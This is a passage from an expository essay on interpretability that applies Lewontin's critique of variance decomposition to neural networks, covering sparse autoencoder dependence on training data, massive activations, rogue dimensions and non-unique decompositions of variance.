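$$Y - m = (G - m) + (E - m) + GE + e.$$

Here $Y$ is the individual's trait, $G$ is the average trait of everyone with the same genotype, and $E$ is the average trait of everyone in the same environment. The interaction $GE$ is the part of the average for that combination of genotype and environment that the two separate deviations don't explain, and $e$ is random error.

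Lewontin pointed out that every term in the equation is in units of the trait, so the equation does not measure the environment. If $E - m$ is small, the environments may hardly differ, or they may differ greatly but the organisms hardly respond. Similarly, a direction in a network can contribute little to the output because its variance or its sensitivity is low. The averages $G$ and $E$ also depend on the mix of genotypes and environments in the population, so Lewontin called the result a local analysis, valid for one population at one time.

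### Norms of reaction

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, the table that gives the trait for each genotype in each environment. Here is an invented one for the heights, in centimetres, of two plant varieties:

| | Cool greenhouse | Warm greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 10 | 20 |
| Variety B | 10 | 12 |

With equal numbers of plants in the four cells, the variance in height is 17. Variety accounts for 4 of this (24%), temperature for 9 (53%) and the interaction for the other 4.

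If a grower moves every plant to the warm greenhouse, temperature's share of the variance drops to zero, even though each plant of variety A is now twice as tall as it would have been in the cool one. A factor that does not vary, such as a gene that everybody carries, gets no share, however essential it is.

One factor's share of the variance also depends on how the other factor is distributed. If the grower keeps nine plants in ten in the cool greenhouse, variety's share of the variance in height drops from 24% to 3%, even though the grower has not changed any plant's genes or the proportions of the two varieties. Lewontin concluded that the apparent separation of causes is an illusion, because the genetic part of the variance depends on the environments and the environmental part depends on the genotypes.

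Holding one factor constant can even raise the total variance. In the balanced population, variety and its interaction with temperature account for almost half of the variance, but fixing the variety does not simply remove that share. The variance falls from 17 to 1 if only variety B is grown, and rises to 25 if only variety A is grown. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had described environmental variance as what would remain if all the genetic variation were removed, and Lewontin used cases like this to show that Jensen was mistaken. To predict the result, a researcher needs the norms of reaction, the present mixture of genotypes and environments, and the value at which the factor will be fixed.

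Real norms of reaction can be just as irregular. Lewontin plotted old data on the survival of fruit-fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome, raised at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few versions had poor survival at every temperature, but most of the curves crossed, so the ranking of the genotypes depended on the temperature.

He added that genotypes are not distributed randomly across environments. A gene for a pigment may affect skin colour, which may lead to discrimination by employers and so to a lower income. An analysis of variance would show only that economic success is heritable, not this chain of causes. Correlated features cause the same problem in a network.

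### When the effects add up

Lewontin allowed one exception, *additivity*, in which the difference between varieties is the same at every temperature. If variety A were always 4 cm taller than variety B, an analysis of variance in one population would give the right effect for every population. On a graph of height against temperature, the two norms of reaction would be parallel. The shares of variance would still depend on the spread of temperatures. If height rose in a straight line with temperature, doubling that spread would quadruple the temperature part of the variance and so reduce variety's share.

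He thought geneticists assumed additivity far too readily, and he objected to each of four reasons for doing so:

- Some people appealed to simplicity, on the grounds that main effects usually outweigh interactions. Lewontin called this a prejudice. In his view interactions tend to predominate as a dynamic system approaches equilibrium.
- Others defended an additive model as a first approximation, like the first terms of a Taylor series. But such a series is accurate only near the point of expansion, here the population mean, so this defence concedes that the analysis is local.
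- A small interaction in the data might seem to justify the assumption. But a population that occupies a narrow range of environments will usually show much less interaction than the full range would. Genes that interact can also produce mostly additive variance.
- Additivity sometimes just suited the conclusion. Lewontin's example was Jensen's graph of IQ against the richness of the environment, in which the genotypes kept the same order everywhere. He said there was no evidence for it.

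The second and third objections apply to a neural network with little change. The network as a whole is not additive, even though its blocks add their outputs to the residual stream, because later layers process the sum nonlinearly.

### A gate with the same weights and different shares

Many recent language models have gates, where the network multiplies one number that it has computed by another. Let the output be $y = h_1h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent, each with variance 1, and have means $m_1$ and $m_2$. Writing $d_1$ and $d_2$ for their deviations from those means,

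$$y = m_1m_2 + m_2d_1 + m_1d_2 + d_1d_2.$$

The last three terms are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances add up to

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = m_2^2 + m_1^2 + 1.$$

The part credited to $h_1$ is $m_2^2$, which depends on the mean of the other factor. The shares for four choices of the means are:

| Mean of $h_1$ | Mean of $h_2$ | Share of $h_1$ | Share of $h_2$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
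| 0 | 3 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.5% |

Swapping the means swaps the shares, although the gate multiplies its inputs the same way throughout. In the first row, $h_2$ has no share of its own, yet holding it at zero would remove all the variation in the output, and holding it at 4 would raise the variance from 10 to 16. The last row illustrates Lewontin's objection to relying on a small interaction. An additive model is very accurate for those inputs but would fail badly on inputs where either factor is close to zero.

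An attention head also multiplies, because its output is the sum of the value vectors of earlier tokens, each multiplied by a weight the head computes. On text where the head always attends to the previous token, the weights hardly vary, so the values account for nearly all the variance in its output. On text where the head only sometimes has a matching token to attend to, and the matching tokens have similar values, the weights account for most of the variance. Entropy neurons multiply too. They change a model's confidence through LayerNorm's divisor, so their effect on the difference between two scores is proportional to that difference.

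### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplification that works on familiar inputs still works on new ones. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The task was to supply the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. The second layer's attention head did this by comparing a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at each earlier position.

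The researchers collected these 32-dimensional keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways. In one, they applied singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and kept only the leading dimensions. In the other, they clustered the vectors and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. They then ran the rest of the model on the simplified vectors and counted how often its prediction stayed the same.

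Four dimensions were enough for nearly 100% agreement with the original model on new strings whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. On patterns absent from training, the original model was still almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version often disagreed with it. Clustering also did worse on unfamiliar patterns. A researcher who had checked the four-dimensional version only on familiar patterns would have had good reason to trust it and would have underestimated how well the original model generalizes.

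Friedman and colleagues think the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions between depths. They suggest two explanations for the gap. The training strings may not have included the variation that mattered, in which case fitting the simplification to more varied strings should help. Or the relevant features may have been present but had too little variance for the simplification to keep them. Only the first is a problem of locality, and the experiment does not establish how much each contributed.

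A simplification that used no data made the original model seem to generalize better than it does. The researchers made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring token. The simplified model behaved like the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better.

The gap also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The researchers simplified one attention head at a time and counted only characters that the original model had predicted correctly. Agreement with the original model was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. In the worst case, where the task was to copy a word from earlier in the function, reducing one head's keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on another language. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible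 difference, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. All these models were small even by the standards of 2023.

### Dictionaries depend on their training text

SAEs trained on much larger models show a similar dependence. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues measured the fraction of variance explained on different kinds of text by two general-purpose SAEs, one for Qwen-2.5-7B and one for Llama-3.1-8B.

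| Text | Qwen dictionary | Llama dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | 0.672 |
| United Nations debates | 0.693 | 0.668 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.551 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.657 |

The models and dictionaries were the same in every row. Both dictionaries lost accuracy on chemistry, but only the Qwen dictionary did badly on Russian, so a dictionary's score on general text does not show how well it will do on other kinds of text.

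Much of what the Qwen dictionary missed in Russian was structure that an SAE could learn. Koriagin and colleagues trained a second, small dictionary of 1,024 features on the errors of the first, and together the two explained 0.725 of the variance on Russian. The model's loss with the reconstruction in place fell from 4.7 to 2.1, so what the first dictionary missed mattered to the model's predictions. The variance explained on general text did not change. In contrast, retraining the whole dictionary on UN debates raised the variance explained there to 0.850 but lowered it on general text to 0.515.

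A dictionary trained for one domain from the start can also outperform a general one in that domain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than a public set of general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models, and recovered more of the loss. Their features included ones for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur. The general-purpose features active on the same text included ones for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an".

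Two SAEs can differ modestly in variance explained but greatly in how well they represent one important feature. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained one SAE on web text and another on chatbot conversations, using the same small Qwen chat model. Each explained about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text and 74–75% on the other. They then tried to rebuild the model's *refusal direction*, the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. One feature from the chat SAE gave a better approximation than 32 from the web SAE. Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are too rare on the web for an SAE with 32,768 features to learn one for them. They trained only one SAE on each corpus, so chance may account for some of the difference.

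The training text also affects which learned features a researcher finds. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared pairs of dictionaries for GPT-2 small by counting the features in one that had a close match in the other. Dictionaries trained on different corpora shared between 6% and 29% of their features. Dictionaries trained on the same corpus from different random starting points shared about 55%, so nearly half of their features still had no close match.

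Text that is unusual for the model may make this instability worse. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of SAEs from different random starts on Pythia-2.8B, a model not trained to follow instructions. The two SAEs in a pair shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had generated, and 13% when trained on a collection of instructions. In other models, however, SAEs trained on ordinary web text were usually slightly more stable than those trained on the model's own output, perhaps because the web text was more varied.

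Individual features also may not keep their meaning across domains. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Gemma 2 that track whether a question has an answer, and found that these features transferred inconsistently to new datasets.

Small changes to the inputs can be enough to change the shares. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small version of GPT-2 on children's stories without typing errors, then tested it on stories with errors added. When every word had an error, almost 30% more learned features became active in one of the model's middle layers. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) found that the final layer's activations concentrate on fewer dimensions as inputs become less familiar. These results are compatible because they concern different layers, and because a vector with few large entries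 may still take many learned features to rebuild. In both cases, a description of the activations on familiar text would be wrong for unfamiliar text.

### When a local answer is enough

Lewontin ended by calling heritability estimates useless. In a commentary published with the reprint, *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, Freese (2006) agreed with most of the argument but thought this conclusion went too far. He replied that a heritability estimate describes a particular population and is meaningful, and possibly useful, to someone who reads it that way. He added that many findings of high heritability had together helped overcome social scientists' reluctance to consider genes at all. Shen and Feldman (2022), by contrast, maintain in *Diversity and its causes* that Lewontin's reasoning remains valid.

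The two sides disagree less than the word "useless" suggests. Lewontin accepted that variance components can predict how fast natural selection will change a population, if the analysis separates additive from non-additive genetic variance. Selection acts on the differences that exist now, so the present population is the right one to study for this purpose. But he rejected using the same numbers to predict the effects of a new environment.

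For a deployed model, the relevant inputs are the ones it will receive. A company whose model only summarizes medical notes could sample its recent traffic, and a dictionary fitted to that sample would describe the model's usual activity reasonably well. General web text would be a poor substitute. The company would have to repeat the analysis as the traffic changed, and it would still need interventions to learn which features affected the summaries.

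A general-purpose chatbot is harder to sample. Its users write in many languages and make typing errors. Suresh and colleagues found that errors in 5% of the words of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 67% to 51%. Some users also deliberately search for inputs that make the model misbehave, so for safety questions, variance shares measured on past traffic often describe the wrong population of inputs. Last month's traffic may contain no example of an attack that somebody invents tomorrow, and a feature that only the attack activates would have had no variance in that sample.

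The model also helps create its own inputs. Freese noted that genes influence the environments people end up in, and compared this to a plant whose genotype affects the sandiness of its soil. Similarly, a chatbot reads its own earlier replies. If an engineer suppresses a feature that makes those replies formal, the user may write less formally too, and every later activation comes from a somewhat different distribution. An analysis of the old conversations would not include this effect.

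Lewontin said that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, but researchers can measure something similar for a network. They can set a feature to several values on each of several kinds of text and record the output. Doing this for every combination of features is impossible, but testing a feature on even two or three dissimilar corpora would show whether its effect is roughly constant or depends heavily on the rest of the text.

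## A few very large activations can dominate the total

In a middle layer of GPT-2, a single direction accounts for 96.7% of the variance. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text and recomputed the principal components, the largest accounted for only 3.9%. Only about one in 77 tokens in the sample was a first token, but the activations on these tokens are so large that they produce almost all of the variance. Many language models have such outliers, sometimes on other tokens as well, and these outliers distort several scores calculated from variance.

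### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these outliers in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Here "activation" means a single entry of a vector, and they loosely define a *massive activation* as an entry whose magnitude is above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median entry. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produced about 40,000 entries at a middle layer, of which at most four were massive. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations always occurred in the same two dimensions, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they occur only on the first token. In some other models, such as Mistral-7B, they also occur on commas and on words like "and".

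In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these values to one or two early feed-forward blocks. Such a block multiplies two transformed copies of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input's coordinate along some direction. When a token's vector lines up with that direction, the block writes huge values to a few fixed dimensions, in nearly fixed proportions. Later blocks add much smaller values to those dimensions, so the huge values remain in the residual stream until a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding roughly equal values of the opposite sign.

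Researchers have not settled how these very large activations arise. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes their onset to a single entry of the block's input passing a threshold. It also found that an assumption behind another 2026 explanation roughly held in only one of six models.

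The tokens with massive activations are usually attention sinks, which receive the attention that a model doesn't need elsewhere. Before each block, the model rescales a token's vector to a standard length. If two entries are enormous, rescaling shrinks the others to almost nothing, so the vector is nearly the same whatever the text. The attention heads therefore compute nearly the same key and value vectors for that token every time. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that later tokens attend mostly to it and that each of them receives nearly the same update from it. The massive activations thus work like a constant that the model adds to its calculations.

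Models can perform well without massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with an explicit constant key and value in each attention head. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed either the massive activations or the attention sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. They conclude that the two occur together largely because modern models normalize the input of each block.

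### Why one direction holds most of the variance

Because the huge values occupy fixed dimensions in fixed proportions, all the affected tokens lie far out in nearly the same direction. The first principal component (PC1) then runs from the ordinary tokens to these outliers. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the tokens carry an extra vector of length $M$ in one direction, and that everything else contributes a variance of $V$. By the same arithmetic as for a feature that is active only on French text, the share of that direction is about

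$$\frac{p(1-p)M^2}{p(1-p)M^2 + V}.$$

If one token in 128 is affected and $M$ is 50 times $\sqrt{V}$, the share is 95%.

PC1's share of the variance depends on text length, because first tokens make up a smaller fraction of longer texts. For Pythia-160M, a small open model, Delisle and Tan measured a share of 88% on chunks of 128 tokens, 67% on chunks of 512 and 33% on contexts of 2,049. The share also varies with depth. In a separate measurement on the same model, PC1 accounted for 5% of the variance before the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the model, it never accounted for more than about 5%, so its dominance comes from training.

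Across the middle layers of ten models, PC1's share ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the first token reduces it drastically in some models and hardly at all in others:

| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first token left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

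The Llama figure holds only if each text begins with the special token that normally marks its start. Without that token, PC1 still explained 91% of the variance after the first position was dropped.

### Large, necessary and almost constant

Whether a direction like this is causally important depends on how one removes it. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-13B to zero at the layer where they first appear, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When they instead set each one to its average over other texts, perplexity stayed at 4.88.

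Delisle and Tan ran a similar comparison on PC1 as a whole. They replaced each token's coordinate along PC1 either with the average over all tokens, which removes all the variance along PC1, or with the average over tokens at the same position in other texts. The table gives the model's loss.

| Model | Intact | Overall average | Average for the position | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
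| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |

PC1 ranks first by variance, and the second column shows that it also matters a great deal. But GPT-2 and Llama need only PC1's usual value at each position, which is the same for every text. Qwen needs more than that, presumably because its massive activations also fall on tokens whose position varies.

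PC1 also has little to do with what a text is about. Delisle and Tan trained linear classifiers to recognize topics, sentiments and emotions from GPT-2's activations. Average accuracy was 80.0% both with PC1 and without it, even though PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance. Classifiers that used only PC1 averaged 38%, close to chance.

### Rogue dimensions in 2021

Measures of similarity have the same weakness. Researchers often compare two activations by their *cosine similarity*, the inner product divided by the product of the lengths. This is a sum with one term per dimension, so a dimension with very large values can dominate it. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the size of each term in the language models GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In GPT-2's final layer, three of the 768 dimensions contributed 97% of the average similarity between two random tokens.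 In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension contributed more than 99%.

A large constant value would raise all the similarities equally without changing their order, so Timkey and van Schijndel also checked which dimensions made the similarities differ. They removed the top three dimensions from GPT-2's final layer and recomputed the similarities. The new similarities explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. They called these dimensions "rogue". Their values often depended on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text.

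They then tested whether the model's behaviour depends on the same dimensions. They set one dimension at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using 10,000 predictions per model. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. Removing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary one, but its effect was far smaller than its share of the similarity.

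This seems to conflict with the collapse of LLaMA2-13B, but the experiments intervened at different depths. Sun, Chen and colleagues removed massive activations before the layers that use them, whereas little computation remains after a final layer. The method of removal may also have hidden part of the effect. Timkey and van Schijndel removed a dimension by zeroing the scale and shift that LayerNorm applies to it. In GPT-2's final layer, the dimension would still have contributed to LayerNorm's divisor, so the test could not detect any influence it had through the divisor.

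To correct for this, they standardized each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Similarities between words then agreed better with human judgments, except in BERT's early layers. But standardizing gives every dimension the same variance, which is also an arbitrary weighting.

### How 99.96% explained can hide a third of the content

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by an SAE has the same weakness, because it weights the unexplained fraction along each principal component by that component's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan worked out what happens when PC1 dominates. They group all the other components together and call the variance along them the *content* variance. If PC1's share is $w_1$, the content's share is $1-w_1$, and the weighted average becomes

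$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w_1}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 99.888% of the variance, so a reconstruction that used PC1 alone would score 99.89%. The remaining 0.112% is the content. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.00037, which means it explains 99.96% of the total variance. But it misses a third of the content, since 0.00037 divided by 0.00112 is 0.33.

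| Model | Share of PC1 | Total variance explained | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |

The Gemma dictionary has the lowest total score in the table, but it rebuilds more of its model's content than the Qwen dictionary, which has the highest score.

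This problem affects public dictionaries to different degrees. In Google's Gemma Scope 2, the content error is typically about twice the reported error. In OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, which rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it, the two errors differ by about 3%. The problem also occurs in the image model DINOv2, where Delisle and Tan found an FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.343. The gap nearly vanished in a version of the model with extra tokens, called registers, that give it somewhere else to store very large activations.

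### Interchangeable pieces

Massive activations can also corrupt a ranking of learned features by ablation effect, which a researcher who distrusts variance might use instead. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points, and counted a feature as recurring if another run had a column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. The features with the largest effects also recurred less often than random ones in Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but not in the two Gemma models, where PC1 is weakest and about nine in ten of the top 50 recurred.

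The cause is that an SAE can build PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose it has to reconstruct $a v$, where $v$ is the PC1 direction and $a$ is a large positive number. It could use one column that points along $v$. Or it could use two columns tilted away from $v$ in opposite directions,

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\; v + \sin\theta\; u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\; v - \sin\theta\; u,$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. If both have the coefficient $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a v$. These SAEs limit how many entries are active but put no price on their size, so for this signal alone every choice of $u$ and $\theta$ is as good as any other. Two runs that start from different random numbers can settle on different ones. Delisle and Tan call the resulting features *tiles*. They found between 38 and 106 in each model, about 1% of the dictionary,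 and almost none recurred.

With $\theta = 60°$, both coefficients equal $a$. Tiles from two runs with perpendicular choices of $u$ have a cosine similarity of 0.25, so they do not count as the same feature. Removing one tile of a pair halves the PC1 signal in the reconstruction and adds an error of length $0.87a$ along $u$, a direction in which the original activation had no component. The squared error is $a^2$, the same as for removing both tiles. At $\theta = 80°$, removing one tile produces about eight times the squared error of removing both.

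A tile can therefore rank as important because removing it breaks a cancellation. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This did 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole features in GPT-2, and 92% as much in Qwen. They also tested 141 of Qwen's PC1-related features together. Removing the perpendicular parts raised the loss by only 0.7, while removing the parts along PC1 raised it by 6.1, as expected if the perpendicular parts mostly cancel when all the features are present. The same test on a larger group of features in GPT-2 was less clear, since removing the perpendicular parts still did more damage than removing the parts along PC1.

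In GPT-2, the distortion comes mostly from the first token. When Delisle and Tan excluded that position from the loss used to rank features, the proportion of the top 50 that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70% with the same dictionaries. The method of removing a feature also matters. In a separate test on GPT-2, they replaced a feature's active values with other active values of the same feature, and 83% of the resulting top 50 recurred, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

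The explanation also predicts that penalizing large coefficients should help, because tilted columns need them. At 60° the two coefficients add up to $2a$, while a single aligned column needs only $a$. Adding this penalty for GPT-2 raised recurrence in the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. But the SAEs did not switch to a single aligned column. The number of partly aligned features rose from about 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The penalty seems to have worked largely by making different runs learn the same pieces.

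### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy they call a *bypass*, which keeps PC1 out of the SAE. They subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back to the reconstruction before the language model continues. So the model still receives the signal it needs for its attention sinks.

With the bypass, recurrence in the top 50 rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5% in every model with unstable top features. In Qwen, the content error fell by a third, and replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.065 instead of 0.115. Most of the gain came from freed capacity, because on tokens with massive activations an ordinary SAE spent about 63 of its 64 active entries on features aligned with PC1. In the other models the content error fell by less than 5%,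 so the bypass improved their ranking much more than their reconstruction.

An existing dictionary needs no retraining, because leaving the PC1-aligned features out of the ranking works nearly as well. The features that replace them have much smaller effects on the loss. In GPT-2, removing one of the new top 50 raised the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50. But the new features are more useful for changing a model's output. Delisle and Tan tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are" by copying the values of five features from a sentence with a different subject. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, this never worked with features from the original top 50, but it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases with features from the filtered ranking. In Gemma-2-2B, where tiles were never a problem, it worked in about 65% of cases with either ranking.

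The bypass does not change other weaknesses of SAEs. Over whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of features recur with the bypass, about the same range as without it. Classifiers that used 20 learned features performed, on average, within one percentage point of those trained without the bypass.

### GPT-2 in eight dimensions

The outliers also complicate the most direct experiment on whether variance measures importance. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (April 2026), Samuel Salfati projected the activations of GPT-2's blocks 3 to 8 onto their leading principal components and measured perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text.

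| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Salfati concluded that high-variance directions are not the ones that matter for the computation. He measured sensitivity by adding a little noise along each principal component and recording the change in the probability of the next token. Sensitivity, averaged over tokens, was about the same in all 768 directions. He inferred that importance, taken as the product of variance and sensitivity, is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard.

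If importance is the product of variance and sensitivity, and sensitivity is the same everywhere, then importance is exactly as concentrated as variance. Keeping 99.9% of the variance would then keep 99.9% of the importance, and perplexity should hardly have changed. It changed more than that, so either the sensitivities differ in a way that the average hides, or the variance in the table is not the variance that matters for most predictions.

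Delisle and Tan's figures suggest that the second explanation accounts for much of the result, though neither paper tested this. Salfati used samples of 256 tokens, so one token in 256 was a first token, and in GPT-2 the first token creates nearly all of PC1's share of the variance. In the layer that Delisle and Tan examined, PC1 alone held more than the 95% that eight dimensions kept in Salfati's experiment. PC1 and the next 64 components together kept about 98% of the total variance but missed 54% of the content. If so, the projections to 8 and 64 dimensions preserved the contrast between the first token and the others but discarded much of what distinguishes the other tokens. That loss would explain why the model failed, so the failure is weak evidence about whether high-variance directions matter less than low-variance ones.

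The first token does not so easily explain the effect of projecting to 256 dimensions. If about 3% of the variance lies outside PC1 and the projection loses 0.1%, it loses only about 3% of the content. Yet perplexity tripled, a rise in loss of 1.1, while the GPT-2 dictionary that missed 14% of the content raised the loss by only 0.08. The comparison is rough, because the dictionary replaced the activations of one layer, while the projection may have been applied to all six blocks in turn, which would compound its errors. But Quemy's compression of a single middle layer, which needed half of GPT-2's coordinates, also suggests that many low-variance directions matter when taken together.

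The experiment also lacks a control. Salfati did not project onto the same number of random directions, so we can't tell from his table whether the leading components are worse than other directions or much better. Delisle and Tan made part of this comparison by removing single directions. In GPT-2, removing the second principal component raised the loss by 0.29, while removing a random direction raised it by only 0.01, so the direction with more variance did matter more. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the second component changed almost nothing, and in Gemma-2-9B it lowered the loss by 0.09.

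In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati also used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in one set of vectors that correlate best with directions in another. He compared the 128 leading principal components of a middle block's output in Mistral 7B with the 128 CCA directions that best predicted the last block's output. The two sets overlapped by only 4%. On a common measure, two random sets of 128 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3%, so these sets were about as unrelated as random ones. CCA rescales all directions to equal variance before looking for correlations, so high-variance directions lose the advantage they have in PCA. The CCA directions predicted the last block's output better than the principal components did, with an R-squared 23% higher, but he did not intervene on them, so this result does not establish their causal importance.

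A researcher could separate most of these explanations in GPT-2 by refitting the components without the first tokens, leaving those tokens intact, and adding random projections of the same size. This would not work in Qwen, where PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance after the first token is removed. The researcher would instead have to exclude every token with massive activations, or set PC1 aside as the bypass does.

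## Very different decompositions can explain the same variance

Setting the outliers aside gives a truer picture of how much ordinary tokens vary, but it does not settle how to divide that variance into parts. Suppose a network writes two independent features, each with variance 1, along directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ that are 60 degrees apart. The covariance matrix is $w_1w_1^\top + w_2w_2^\top$. Its eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of the two directions, and the variances along them are

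$$1+\cos 60^\circ = 1.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\cos 60^\circ = 0.5.$$

The first principal component explains 75% of the variance and the second explains 25%, but neither is a feature. The coordinate along the first is $0.87(f_1+f_2)$, and the coordinate along the second is $0.5(f_1-f_2)$, so each mixes the features equally. PCA can't recover the features here because it only returns perpendicular directions.

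Suppose a later layer computes a score equal to $f_1$, which is $0.58c_1 + c_2$ in terms of the two coordinates. Squared sensitivity times variance is $0.33 \times 1.5 = 0.5$ for the first component and $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ for the second. A researcher who analysed the score this way would find that it depends equally on two components, although it depends on only one of the two features.

Starting from the features themselves doesn't give a unique answer either. The coordinate along $w_1$ is $f_1 + 0.5f_2$, which has variance 1.25, so a researcher who starts with $w_1$ will credit it with 62.5% of the variance and leave 37.5% for the rest. A researcher who starts with $w_2$ will credit $w_2$ with the 62.5% instead.

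More generally, the variance that a set of perpendicular directions explains depends only on the subspace they span. If the columns of $U$ are unit vectors along these directions, they reconstruct $x-\mu$ as $UU^\top(x-\mu)$. Rotating the directions within the subspace replaces $U$ with $UR$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix. Because $RR^\top$ is the identity matrix, $UR(UR)^\top = UU^\top$, so every rotation gives the same reconstruction of every activation. A high score is therefore evidence about the subspace but not about the individual directions.

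### The term that comes first takes most of the variance

Geneticists face a similar choice when they divide up genetic variance. Suppose a gene comes in two versions, A and a, so that a person carries aa, Aa or AA. The gene acts additively if the trait for Aa is halfway between the traits for aa and AA. A is dominant if Aa gives the same trait as AA. The usual analysis first fits a straight line to the trait against the number of copies of A. The variance this line explains is the *additive variance*, and the rest of the genetic variance counts as dominance variance.

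Huang and Mackay (2016), in *Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, reversed the order. They coded the three genotypes as 0, 2 and 2, fitted that line first, and counted the remainder as additive. If both versions of the gene are equally common, their formulas give these shares of the genetic variance to whichever coding comes first:

| How the gene acts | Additive coding first | Dominance coding first |
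|---|---|---|
| Additively | 100% | 67% |
| A is fully dominant | 67% | 100% |

Each coding explains all of the variance when it is right and two thirds when it is wrong. The wrong coding's share is the squared correlation between the two codings, so it is the same whichever coding is right.

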